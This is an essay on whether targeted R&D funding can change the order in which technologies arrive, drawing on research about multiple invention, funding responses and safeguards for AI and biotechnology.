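# Can targeted R&amp;D funding change the order in which technologies arrive?

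## What would it mean to change the order in which technologies arrive?

Differential technology development is the strategy of changing the relative timing of technologies to reduce risk. People who follow it try to speed up a protective technology, delay a hazardous one, or both, so that the protection is available when the danger appears. They usually use push funding, which pays for research before there are results (grants, contracts), and pull funding, which promises money for a result (prizes, purchase commitments). Governments can also restrict the hazardous technology, for instance with export controls. The strategy works only if money or rules can change which technology comes first.

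The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. He argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential, and a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating microscopic machines could be fatal. But he thought people can affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps their sequence. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had offensive capabilities. For biotechnology, he urged research on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and wanted to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

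Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, recast this as a consideration for research policy and sorted protective technologies into three kinds. Anders Sandberg, one of the group, gives examples in his own chapter, *Differential Technology Development*. A safety technology modifies the hazardous one so that it does less harm. Sandberg's example is carbon capture at a power station, and a more familiar one is a car's catalytic converter. A defensive technology lowers the risk without changing the hazardous technology. Sandberg puts seat belts here because the basic car stays the same, though they could as easily count as a modification. A substitute does the same job with less danger, like the refrigerants that replaced those that damage the ozone layer. These distinctions matter to funders mostly because a safety technology has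 to fit the technology it modifies, so engineers may be unable to finish it until they have something similar to work on. A substitute can often be developed without the hazardous technology.

Speeding up protective technologies also has a practical advantage over banning dangerous ones. A ban needs nearly everyone to comply, while, as Sandberg points out, a single willing funder can start a protective project even if all the others misjudge its value. Restrictions are still worth considering. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since a lock on a house is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar.

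Nielsen's larger complaint is that people often cannot tell which technologies are protective. A country with a missile shield may feel freer to strike first, even though the shield looks defensive. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth getting early, because it would help against the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would put work on it in that category. Even specialists with good reason to look closely can miss what research could be used for. Sandberg recounts how Soviet military censors in the 1960s saw no reason to hold back Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar. American engineers then translated the work and used it for the stealth bomber.

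Sandbrink and colleagues accept that the strategy requires foreseeing a technology's effects and shifting its timing, and they judge both "sometimes viable". The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but keeps that verdict. Nielsen's objection concerns foresight, and it is somewhat weaker when the funder names the hazard. People can check the claim that quantum-safe encryption protects against code-breaking by quantum computers, unlike the general claim that encryption is defensive.

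A rival view is that relative timing needs no special attention because faster science in general already favours defence. Bostrom had counted developments that advance offence and defence equally as neutral. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers a simple model in which such developments favour defence. Large organisations have the newest capabilities, and small ones trail them by T years. If defenders use the newest capabilities and the attackers are small organisations, the ratio of defence to offence is proportional to (1 + g)^T, where g is the yearly growth rate of science. With a ten-year lag, raising growth from 2% to 4% increases that ratio by about a fifth. The benefit disappears if small groups can use every new capability immediately, and the model gives little reassurance where the hazard comes from the leading organisations themselves.

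### Why timing can matter if everything arrives anyway

The order in which technologies arrive may seem unimportant if people will eventually build everything that is possible. Bostrom put forward a version of this premise, the technological completion conjecture. As stated in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), it holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. He did not treat the conjecture as certain. It would be false if some capability stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if nobody ever developed a feasible one.

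The conjecture doesn't specify when technologies will arrive, though. Bostrom allowed that the direction of research funding might bring some capabilities sooner, with neglected ones following once better instruments and understanding had made them easy. He also noted that the consequences may depend on the order. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Differential technological development*, he argued that a technology's impact is shaped by when it is developed, by whom and in what context, and that policymakers can affect these by "turning funding spigots on or off".

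The order matters partly because people do not get back what they lose while they wait for a technology. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and argues that the reverse order would have prevented the massive pandemics of the New World. Perhaps so, but somebody would have had to carry the vaccine across the Atlantic and give it to the people there. Sandberg himself notes that Chinese records describe inoculation against smallpox from 1549, less than sixty years after Columbus's first crossing, and that the practice may be centuries older, but its use in China did not protect people in the Americas.

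The other reason is path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make later work on the same line cheaper and more attractive. The technology that comes first attracts investment and users, and regulators write their rules around it. Safeguards added late often work badly. Permissive action links, locks that stop a nuclear weapon from being fired without a code, date from the 1960s, but Sandberg reports that the American military was slow to implement them for years and may have set the codes to a row of zeros. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast to scale up a technology whose risks are unknown, similarly assumes, when it considers safeguards, that the harms become no easier to fix, and possibly harder, as the technology spreads.

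### Four claims that are easy to confuse

*Arrival* is the date at which a technology first works well enough for its intended use. It comes after the first description (Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew centuries before there were helicopters) and before wide adoption. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the funding or restriction, and *earlier arrival* means that a technology arrived sooner than in the counterfactual. *Reordering* is a stricter condition, met only when an intervention makes technology A arrive before technology B and B would otherwise have come first. The *exposed period* runs from the arrival of a hazard to the arrival of its protective technology. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes a similar "period of vulnerability", which ends only when adequate defences are deployed and so would usually be longer. *Spillover* is progress in one technology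 caused by research on another.

Someone who reports that a research programme worked may mean any of the following, and each is harder to show than the one before:

1. Funding raised activity in a field.
2. It made a technology arrive earlier.
3. It changed the order relative to another named technology.
4. The new order lasted long enough to matter.

Counts of papers, patents and researchers can support a claim about activity, especially when compared with counts from a similar field that got no new money. They are easy to collect, but they can overstate what the funding achieved, because scientists relabel existing work to suit a grant or leave a neighbouring field where they were doing just as much good.

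To show that funding made a technology arrive earlier, a historian has to compare the date it arrived with the date it would have arrived without the funding. Nobody can observe the second date, so the historian has to estimate it from indirect evidence, such as how far behind the nearest rival team was, how fast the field was moving before the funding, or what happened in a country that did not fund the work. Multiple invention, where several people independently make or nearly make the same thing, counts against a large effect, because one of the others would probably have succeeded soon afterwards.

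Showing that funding changed the order of two technologies requires estimating its effect on when each arrived, since it may have moved both. It also requires naming the hazardous technology that the safety technology now precedes, because "funding put safety ahead" is otherwise too vague to be true or false.

Whether the new order lasted long enough depends on how long people need to put the protection to use, and on whether the hazard changes in the meantime so that the protection no longer fits. A six-month lead helps little if installation takes two years. What people do with the lead also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models rules for slowing AI development that use up a one-year lead while safety research continues. If that research turns out to be only a quarter as productive as the model's fitted value, a rule that caps risk raises the probability of catastrophe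 by 20.1 percentage points compared with going at full speed, because development has to slow so much that a lower monthly danger adds up over many more months. The size and even the direction of such results depend on how the model specifies safety research and the hazard, so the number should not carry much weight, though the mechanism seems plausible.

### The arithmetic of the gap

Suppose a hazard is due at the start of 2030 and its safeguard at the start of 2033. Funding brings the safeguard forward by *a* years and, through spillover, brings the hazard forward by *b* years. The gap shrinks from three years to 3 − (*a* − *b*), so the order reverses only if *a* − *b* is greater than three.

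| Case | Hazard arrives | Safeguard arrives | Exposed period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No funding | 2030 | 2033 | 3 years |
| *a* = 4, *b* = 1.5 | mid-2028 | 2029 | 0.5 years |
| *a* = 4, *b* = 0.5 | mid-2029 | 2029 | none: the safeguard leads by 0.5 years |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 2 | 2028 | 2032 | 4 years |

When *a* is 4 and *b* is 1.5, the hazard still arrives before the safeguard, because spillover brings the hazard forward too. An evaluator could easily miss this and conclude that the order has reversed, by comparing the safeguard's new date, 2029, with the hazard's old date, 2030. When spillover is larger than the direct effect, as in the bottom row, a safety grant leaves people exposed for longer than no grant would.

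Even in the case where the order stays the same, the exposed period falls from three years to six months, which may be most of what a funder could hope for. But the hazard also appears eighteen months sooner. That is worth accepting if the safeguard stops nearly all the harm once it arrives. If it stops only half, the extra eighteen months with the hazard do real harm that the length of the exposed period doesn't capture.

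The same formula covers restrictions, with *b* as a negative number. A control that delays the hazard by two years without affecting the safeguard produces the same gain as speeding up only the safeguard by two years. If the control also deprives safety researchers of materials they need, *a* becomes negative too, and some or all of the gain is lost.

Real arrival dates are not known in advance, so the two cases where *a* is 4 differ less than they first appear to. Suppose the expected gap is three years, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of three years. The safeguard has about a 16% chance of coming first with no help. A net gain of 2.5 years raises that to 43%, and a net gain of 3.5 years raises it to 57%. On the central estimates, only the grant with the larger gain reverses the order, but the two grants' chances of success differ by only about 13 percentage points, and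 either grant is much better than nothing. A funder can therefore reasonably pay for a shift in the odds, although a historian will later see only one outcome and have to argue about what the odds had been.

### Why the question comes up for AI

AI funders have reason to ask the question now because companies may deploy consequential new abilities faster than anyone can assess them and respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this mismatch as an interval between changes that is shorter than the response time. Many of the leading AI companies also want more time for safeguards, according to *Technology Speed Limits*. Funding safeguards early looks like a way to gain that time without stopping anyone.

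The candidates for early funding include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and evaluation, the testing of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Funders want these ready before frontier capabilities, meaning what the most advanced AI models of the day can do. Because the frontier keeps moving, it has no single arrival date. Anyone who claims a reordering therefore has to pick a level of capability, such as the ability to run a cyberattack from start to finish without human help, and ask whether a given tool worked on models of that level before they came into use. A fast pace of change does not by itself prove that safeguards are falling behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the gap between capability and control widens only if capability grows faster than control, which depends on how often changes come, how large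 each one is, and how much each new safeguard achieves.

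## How fixed is the order of invention?

Many inventions had more than one independent inventor, and sociologists have long taken this as a sign that inventions come when conditions are ripe, regardless of who is working on them. If that is right, a funder can do little to change when a technology arrives or which of two arrives first.

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They included calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent a few hours before Elisha Gray. The sociologist Robert Merton collected more than 250 cases and concluded in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). In his view, discoveries with a single discoverer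 are the ones that need explaining. Some of the best evidence comes from Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished that other scientists later found without having seen his work.

But calling a discovery "inevitable" can mean only that someone would make it eventually. Ogburn and Thomas counted Gregor Mendel's 1865 results on heredity and their rediscovery in 1900 as one case of multiple discovery. A sociologist may accept that as evidence of inevitability, but a funder would consider the 35 years between them a delay.

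Merton thought a discovery was inevitable only if enough competent people worked on the problem, a condition that people often drop. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he pointed out that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many competent people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. He warned that if a funding agency pays only one team to avoid duplication, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable".

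Funders mostly want to know what adding inventors would do, but multiple invention is evidence about the effect of removing one. Bell and Gray's near-tie suggests that the telephone would have come at about the same time without Bell. It doesn't show whether the telephone would have come earlier if someone had paid ten more people to work on it in 1866.

### Counting rival inventors

A list of inventions that several people made independently cannot show how common such inventions are, because nobody lists the ones that had only one inventor. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, starts instead from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He took the roughly 190 entries from 1800 to 1970 and looked for other people who had pursued each invention. He found other people for 105 of them (55%). In 72 cases (38%), more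 than one effort succeeded or came close.

The 105 cases include serious attempts that failed, and written descriptions, as long as the mechanism could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a transistor-like device counts, although he probably never built one and almost certainly couldn't have made it work with the materials of the time. If Bell Labs had not made its transistor in the 1940s, Lilienfeld's patent would not have supplied a working one. The 72 cases are therefore much better evidence about when technologies arrive, though even in some of those the inventions may have been years apart.

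For the other 118 inventions, Potter found nobody else who succeeded or came close. This doesn't prove that nobody else would have invented them, because rivals have good reason to stop once an invention is public.

Potter also had to decide which efforts were independent. He left out Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber because Hancock seems to have begun after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Other cases were less clear, and where historians called two efforts independent, he generally accepted their judgment. The share of inventions with multiple efforts varied little between 1800 and 1970, or across electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions, though the samples are too small to rule out moderate differences.

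### The odds that somebody else would have done it

In ordinary research, scientists duplicate each other much less often. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews several attempts to measure the rate and settles on 2–3% for papers. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current work. If they were on average halfway through their projects, about 2.5% of projects would eventually be beaten. In structural biology, where researchers deposit finished protein models in a shared database before publication, Hill and Stein found that more than one team had separately worked on 2.9% of proteins.

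The rate of duplicate invention seems to be far lower for patents. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent, and the patent office held a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. Clancy counts 1,329 decisions in these proceedings from 1998 to 2014 against about 6.3 million successful applications, or about 0.02%, even if every decision involved a true duplicate.

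Clancy then asks how long an idea would go unpublished if a researcher dropped it. Suppose a project takes one year, and the chance that someone else publishes it is *p* in every year. The probability that nobody has published it after 20 years is then (1 − *p*)^20, which is 67% if *p* is 2% and 54% if *p* is 3%. So a dropped idea has less than an even chance of being published by someone else within two decades. If the project takes two years and the 2–3% chance covers both, the probability that nobody publishes it in that time rises to 74–82%.

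The weakest assumption here is that *p* is constant. Clancy points out that progress in neighbouring areas may make a missed idea easier to find, or researchers may never come back to it. He also doubts that all ideas have the same *p*, which explains most of the gap between his figures and Potter's.

### Famous inventions and ordinary ideas

Potter's list contains only inventions that changed history, and many of them solved problems that plenty of people already wanted to solve. Lamps that set off explosions in mines were an obvious danger, so several people designed safer ones. Most papers and patents address problems that fewer people are trying to solve. Clancy finds the same pattern within science. In structural biology, papers on proteins whose structures more than one team had solved received an average of 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. The most popular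 group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

If an important idea has a 10% yearly chance of rediscovery instead of 2–3%, the probability that nobody finds it in 20 years drops to 12%. Clancy offers the 10% as an illustration, not a measurement. Still, both sets of findings can easily be true. Suppose one idea in ten is popular and has a 20% yearly chance of rediscovery, while the others have a 0.5% chance. The average is then about 2.5%, in line with the surveys. Nearly all the popular ideas would be rediscovered within 20 years, but about nine in ten of the others would not.

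Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as the same discovery. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. They conclude that breakthroughs are usually made more than once, independently, as Merton thought. But they measure whether papers do the same job, and different discoveries can do the same job. They compare displacement to light bulbs replacing candles, but gas lamps replaced candles too. Either may do for someone who only needs light, but a safety technology has to fit a particular hazard, so a different answer to the same general problem may be useless.

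Clancy suggests that the ideas most at risk of a long delay are those whose importance people see only afterwards, because few researchers are looking for them. Potter is less worried, since his list includes discoveries of that kind, such as electrical induction, and still shows many multiples. He calls this weak evidence, and it may be weaker than he allows, because an important idea that everyone missed would not be on Wikipedia's timeline.

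### How long inventions wait

An invention can arrive decades late even when several people come up with it at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas credited five people with discovering ether as an anaesthetic between 1842 and 1846, but Humphry Davy had suggested in 1800 that another gas, nitrous oxide, might be useful in surgery. The discoveries in the 1840s show that no single person was indispensable by then, but they don't show that patients had to wait that long.

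In 2026 Potter tried to measure such delays directly. He used Anthropic's AI model Claude to estimate, for 166 inventions, the time between when each first became possible and when it was invented. *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that most could not have come much earlier. The aeroplane, for instance, was not possible until there was an engine with enough power for its weight. The estimated delays became shorter after 1900, and some of the long ones were in medicine. The post presents the general result as reassuring, since it means that people tend to invent useful things soon after they can.

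I would not lean on these estimates very hard.

 

Claude had to decide which earlier advances each invention needed, and historians disagree about that even for well-studied cases. It had also learned from histories written by people who knew the outcome, which can make the steps before an invention look more necessary than they were. And a list of inventions leaves out everything that is possible today but that nobody has made yet, so the sample understates how long inventions take to appear once they are possible.

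There are also documented exceptions that don't depend on a model's judgement. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Bright Idea*, scientists could have built a laser in the 1930s, but the first working laser was not built until 1960. Marginal Revolution's own examples of late ideas include randomised clinical trials, which needed patients, records and a way to assign treatments by chance, but no new machine.

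Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* distinguishes two requirements for an invention, technical feasibility and a market. If an invention is delayed after the science and materials are in place, the reason may simply be that nobody would have paid for it. Funders can shorten this kind of delay much more easily than one caused by missing science, because their money can substitute for customers' spending.

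Even when both conditions hold, somebody has to find a design that works. Potter (2026), in *Technology as a Search Problem*, describes invention as a search through a huge number of possible arrangements, in which each useful piece of information rules out many of them. Would-be aviators in the 19th century knew they needed wings, propulsion and control, but spent years building combinations that did not fly. Potter attributes the Wright brothers' success largely to how quickly they gathered information. Research money can shorten this search by paying for more or better tests.

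### When scientists lose touch with each other

If existing knowledge dictated the next discovery, two groups that started with the same knowledge would keep making the same discoveries after losing contact. The First World War was close to a test of this. It split science into an Allied camp and a German-led one, delayed foreign journals and ended most shared conferences. Allied scientists continued to boycott their former colleagues after the fighting stopped.

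Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, traced the effects in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. The share of citations going to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85%, relative to work from home. Scientists probably did not know about the new work, rather than refusing to cite the enemy out of patriotism, because citations to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall disproportionately. Research topics also diverged, with the similarity of paper titles across the two camps falling by half a standard deviation relative to titles from home. Clancy adds that the gap widened each year of the war and then stopped growing, but did not fully close.

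The split also slowed some fields more than others. American biochemists had relied on leading research from abroad, while American biologists relied more on domestic work. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on research from the other camp also produced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents, so the split probably harmed technology too. This is good evidence that an outside shock can change the relative pace of two fields for years, but it doesn't show that the order of invention changed. Iaria and colleagues did not follow pairs of technologies to see which arrived first, and similar titles are only a rough guide to similar discoveries.

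Soviet mathematics was cut off for much longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied what happened after the Soviet Union collapsed and its mathematicians could move and publish freely. In the passages Clancy quotes, they describe how Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up areas of mathematics in Moscow that American mathematicians had worked on much less than their numbers would suggest. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems.

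The story concerns a single hard problem, so it cannot show how much each side had missed. American citations to Soviet papers rose sharply once contact resumed, which suggests there was plenty worth reading. But Clancy notes that neither the total number of papers nor the citations they received changed much. The most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or mathematicians on both sides may have found them separately. Clancy proposes checking how many of the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that stayed inside the country had an American equivalent, which would be a much better test than the anecdotes.

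### What a funder can still change

A technology can't arrive before its prerequisites. Attempts to fund aeroplanes before anyone had a light enough engine would mostly have failed. A funder can pay for the engine instead, but prerequisites often have many uses, so funding one to get a safeguard sooner may also bring forward the hazard it is meant to protect against.

Once the prerequisites exist, the gain from funding depends heavily on how many teams are already working on the problem. Suppose each team has an independent 5% chance of success each year. With *n* teams, the yearly chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^*n*, and the average wait in years is one divided by that chance.

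| Teams already at work | Average wait | Average wait with one more team | Time gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 years | 10.3 years | 9.7 years |
| 5 | 4.4 years | 3.8 years | 8 months |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 2.3 years | 2 months |

The 5% figure is hypothetical, and real teams are not independent, since they read the same papers and often make the same mistakes. If they all lack the same prerequisite, none can succeed. But the pattern should hold fairly widely. An extra grant in a crowded field brings an invention forward slightly, while the same grant in a neglected field might bring one forward by years. The pattern also supports Merton's objection to the label "wasteful duplication", because a second team can add almost as much to the chance of success as the first.

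Funding neglected problems is risky because researchers may be ignoring them for good reason. The funder has to identify important ideas before most specialists do. This may be easier for protective technologies than for most others, because someone who expects a particular hazard can see the need for a safeguard before there is a market for it.

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy expects the major kinds of technology to appear eventually in almost any version of history, but thinks policy can greatly affect their timing, sequence and details. This is his judgment from many strands of research, and none of the studies above directly shows a funder reversing the order of two technologies. Funding probably has the best chance of changing the order when the hazard is still some years away and few people are working on a safeguard that is already feasible.

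## How far does research follow money?

Funding a neglected safeguard can make it arrive sooner only if the money draws in people who would otherwise work on something else. Economists have tested how readily this happens among companies, which follow expected sales, and academic scientists, who depend on grants. Both groups respond to money, but companies seem to respond more in late development than in early research, and scientists respond mainly when the new topic is close to their old one.

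### Why inventors improve some technologies and neglect others

The main economic theory on this question is called directed technical change. Daron Acemoglu set out the standard version in *Directed Technical Change* (2002). Suppose companies can improve either technology A or technology B. In simplified form, the profit from improving A, relative to B, is

*v* = *p*^*k* × *m*

where *p* is the price of what A produces relative to what B produces, *m* is the number of people who work with A for each one who works with B, and *k* is a positive number that depends on how production works. The *market-size effect* is the *m* in the formula: an improvement earns more if more people will use it. The *price effect* is the *p*: an improvement earns more if it helps to make something expensive, so scarcity attracts inventors.

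The two effects often oppose each other, because when more people work with a technology, they produce more and their product becomes cheaper. Suppose A has twice as many users as B, and its product sells for 20% less as a result. If *k* is 2, then *v* is 0.8² × 2, or 1.28, and improving A is 28% more profitable. If the product sold for 40% less, *v* would be 0.72 and companies would improve B instead. In Acemoglu's model, the larger market outweighs the lower price when buyers can easily replace one product with the other, because the price then doesn't fall far.

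Acemoglu also allows for path dependence in research. If past research on technology A helps new research on A more than it helps research on technology B, a head start for A tends to grow. This is why models of clean and dirty energy often support early subsidies.

The theory also suggests why markets tend to supply safeguards late. For a safety technology, such as a filter for a new kind of power station, *m* is close to zero until people use the hazardous technology, so companies have little reason to start before then. Substitutes face less of this problem because companies can sell them to people who already want the same job done.

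### Do companies follow the market?

Acemoglu and Linn (2004) found, in *Market Size in Innovation*, that a 1% larger potential market led to about 5% more new non-generic drugs. They used changes in the age of the American population to measure potential markets, because as a large generation grows older, more people need the drugs that older people take, regardless of which drugs researchers develop. Just counting new drugs in large and small markets would not show whether market size affects research, because a good new drug creates its own market.

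Later work found a response about twenty times weaker. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* examines drugs worldwide and predicts the size of each market from deaths and national income. It estimates that a market 10% larger brings only 2.5% more new treatments. The two studies cover different countries and count new drugs differently, which may explain some of the gap but surely not all.

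The disagreement matters a lot for timing. Suppose new drugs for some disease arrive at random, one every ten years on average, and the market grows by 10%. The average wait falls to about six years on the first estimate and to about nine years and nine months on the second. A funder trying to close a three-year gap would therefore succeed only if the first estimate is right.

Changes in vaccine policy have clear dates, which makes their effect on research easier to test. Amy Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), studied American policies that made vaccines against particular diseases more profitable, such as the 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B. Clinical trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases rose about 2.5-fold relative to diseases the policies didn't cover. Most of the increase seems to have come from companies taking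 existing ideas into trials, since she did not find a similar rise in earlier-stage research.

Ge and Cheng (2025) found a similar split in their study of the World Health Organization (WHO), *Can International Organizations Shape Technology Development?* United Nations agencies buy only vaccines whose quality the WHO has approved, and in 2017 the WHO published a list of the kinds it most wanted to approve. Among the 258 approved vaccines in the study, the share of kinds that the list ranks as high priority rose from about 20% before 2018 to about 42% from 2018 on. Manufacturers outside the West accounted for the increase, and Ge and Cheng think many of them were making generic versions of existing vaccines.

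Early research did not follow the priority list. Ge and Cheng collected data on American and European research grants, patents, and 24,073 clinical trials for 38 diseases. After the list came out, higher-priority diseases did not gain more of any of these than lower-priority ones.

Neither result is conclusive. The rise in approvals comes from a before-and-after comparison without a control group of vaccines, so it might have happened anyway. The null result on research covers only a few years, which included the COVID-19 pandemic. The list also signalled demand without committing any money, which is a far weaker promise than an advance market commitment, in which donors agree beforehand to buy a vaccine at a set price. The study is therefore better evidence about the limits of announcements than about the limits of funding.

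### Do grants produce more inventions?

The effect of grants is hard to measure because funders give money to fields that already look promising. A field might produce many inventions after a large grant even if the grant achieved nothing. The best studies compare projects that only just won funding with projects that only just missed it.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, studied grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of medical research. Committees of scientists score the applications, and each NIH institute funds them in order of rank until its budget runs out. Luck largely decides which applications near the cut-off are funded, so some combinations of disease and scientific method happen to have more than half of their borderline applications funded, and others fewer. Azoulay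 and colleagues treated the extra funding as a windfall and asked whether the areas that received it later led to more patents.

Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies, or roughly one patent for every two or three grants. They followed citations from patents to scientific papers, then traced those papers to the grants that funded them, so they could count inventions in any field and after any delay.

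Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. This suits a funder who wants better medicine in general, but it is a problem for one who wants a particular technology first. The patents for other diseases were spread widely, so no other disease gained as much as the intended one. But when the money is for a safeguard, a dangerous technology based on the same science could receive much more than an average share of the spillover.

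Grants to companies also increase activity. The American government's Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme gives a small first award to test an idea and a larger second award to develop it. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared companies ranked just above and just below the cut-off for the Department of Energy's awards. A first award roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital, from 10% to 19% in an earlier version of the paper.

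The effect on patents is less certain. In *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a report for the department, Howell (2019) used records on more than 4,500 applicants from 1995 to 2013 and found that a first award of up to $150,000 raised patents, weighted by later patents' citations, by about 250%. Yet the National Academies give the increase in her 2017 paper as "at least 30 percent". Because the estimates differ so much between versions, they are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

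The larger award, of up to $1 million, had less effect per dollar and no clear effect on revenue or employment. One reason may be that the stronger companies did not apply for it. Howell reports in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, that almost 40% of first-award winners never applied for the second.

Howell could not see how the companies spent their grants or what their new patents covered. So her results show that companies with grants invent more, but not whether they invent what the funder wanted.

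### Asking for a particular invention

Asking for a safeguard in very exact terms can backfire. The US Air Force used to run its SBIR competitions on narrow topics, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran an open competition, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) compared companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost in each type of competition.

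Winning an open award raised a company's chance of later getting an ordinary military contract by 11.4 percentage points, and its chance of getting a patent by 8.9 points. Winning an award on a narrow topic raised neither chance, but it did raise the chance of winning another SBIR award, so some companies may have become specialists in applying for these awards.

Howell and colleagues found that the narrow awards did not lead to more military contracts. This matters because two of their other measures, venture capital and patents, may favour products with civilian buyers. A special coating could serve the Air Force well without either, but a useful one should have led to military contracts. The narrow topics that left companies more freedom did lead to more patents. A funder of safeguards may therefore do better to describe the danger precisely and leave the design to the applicants.

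### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets money aside for a topic it has chosen and calls for applications. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topics. Myers compared the text of each call with the earlier papers of scientists who might apply, and looked at how that similarity and the money on offer affected whether they applied.

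Moving a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity requires about four times as much expected grant money, or an extra $1 million a year according to the abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Using the same animals, a very similar next project would test a dengue vaccine, and a move of average size would test a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. The fourfold increase is what it would take to move the scientist from the dengue project to the DNA vaccine project.

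Whether scientists applied for funding depended far more on how close the call was to their earlier work than on money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the closest 1% had about 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

Scientists who change fields may need new equipment, and a single laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000. They may also have spent years acquiring knowledge that is of little use elsewhere. Other scientists can be a barrier too. Myers cites research showing that when a prominent scientist dies early, researchers from neighbouring fields move in, perhaps because the field has lost a gatekeeper or a strong competitor.

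These results need not discourage funders, who only have to attract enough good scientists rather than move the average one. Some of those scientists may already work close to the topic. Myers found that the scientists who applied to targeted calls were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Calls are also often broader than the requests that prompted them. When Congress asked for work on the Zika virus during the 2016–17 outbreak, the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a general call for countermeasures against dangerous pathogens, which more scientists could answer without going far from their usual work.

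The estimate may also apply fairly well to neglected safeguards. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps, so the calls probably cover topics that scientists had been avoiding.

Changing the terms of a grant does little to make researchers bolder. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked American professors what they would do with an imaginary grant of random size and length. Making a grant 15–30% larger or longer changed the chance that they would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Larger grants made them slightly more likely to expand what they were already doing, and smaller grants slightly more likely to try something less related. People may behave differently with real money than they say they would in a survey, but these answers fit the evidence from the NIH that funders change a field more by choosing whom to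 pay than by changing what those people want to do.

Paying for doctoral places in a neglected field is probably a cheaper way to fill it than paying professors to switch, because students have less to give up. It is also slower, because a doctorate takes several years and most new graduates need more time before they can lead a project.

### Does public money replace private money?

*Crowding out* happens when public funding leads companies to spend less of their own money. If a government puts $10 million into battery research and companies cut their budgets by $4 million, the field gains only $6 million. *Crowding in* happens when companies spend more because public research gives them something to build on.

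Most of the stronger studies find little crowding out. Azoulay and colleagues counted all private patents in the areas that NIH research might have influenced, including patents that cited none of it. The total rose, which would not have happened if companies had let the government pay for work they were going to do anyway. Howell concludes that the first SBIR awards did not displace private capital either, and that they let projects go ahead that would otherwise have stalled.

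Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied a much larger flow of money in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, using data on industries across rich countries and on companies in France. Governments tend to support industries that are already growing, so they used changes in military research budgets, which depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's prospects. When government research funding for an industry rose by 10%, companies increased their own research spending by roughly 5%. This is clear evidence of crowding in, but defence ministries also buy the finished product, and companies probably did some of this spending to win those contracts. A charity that funds the development of a safeguard but doesn't plan to buy it should therefore expect a smaller increase in private spending.

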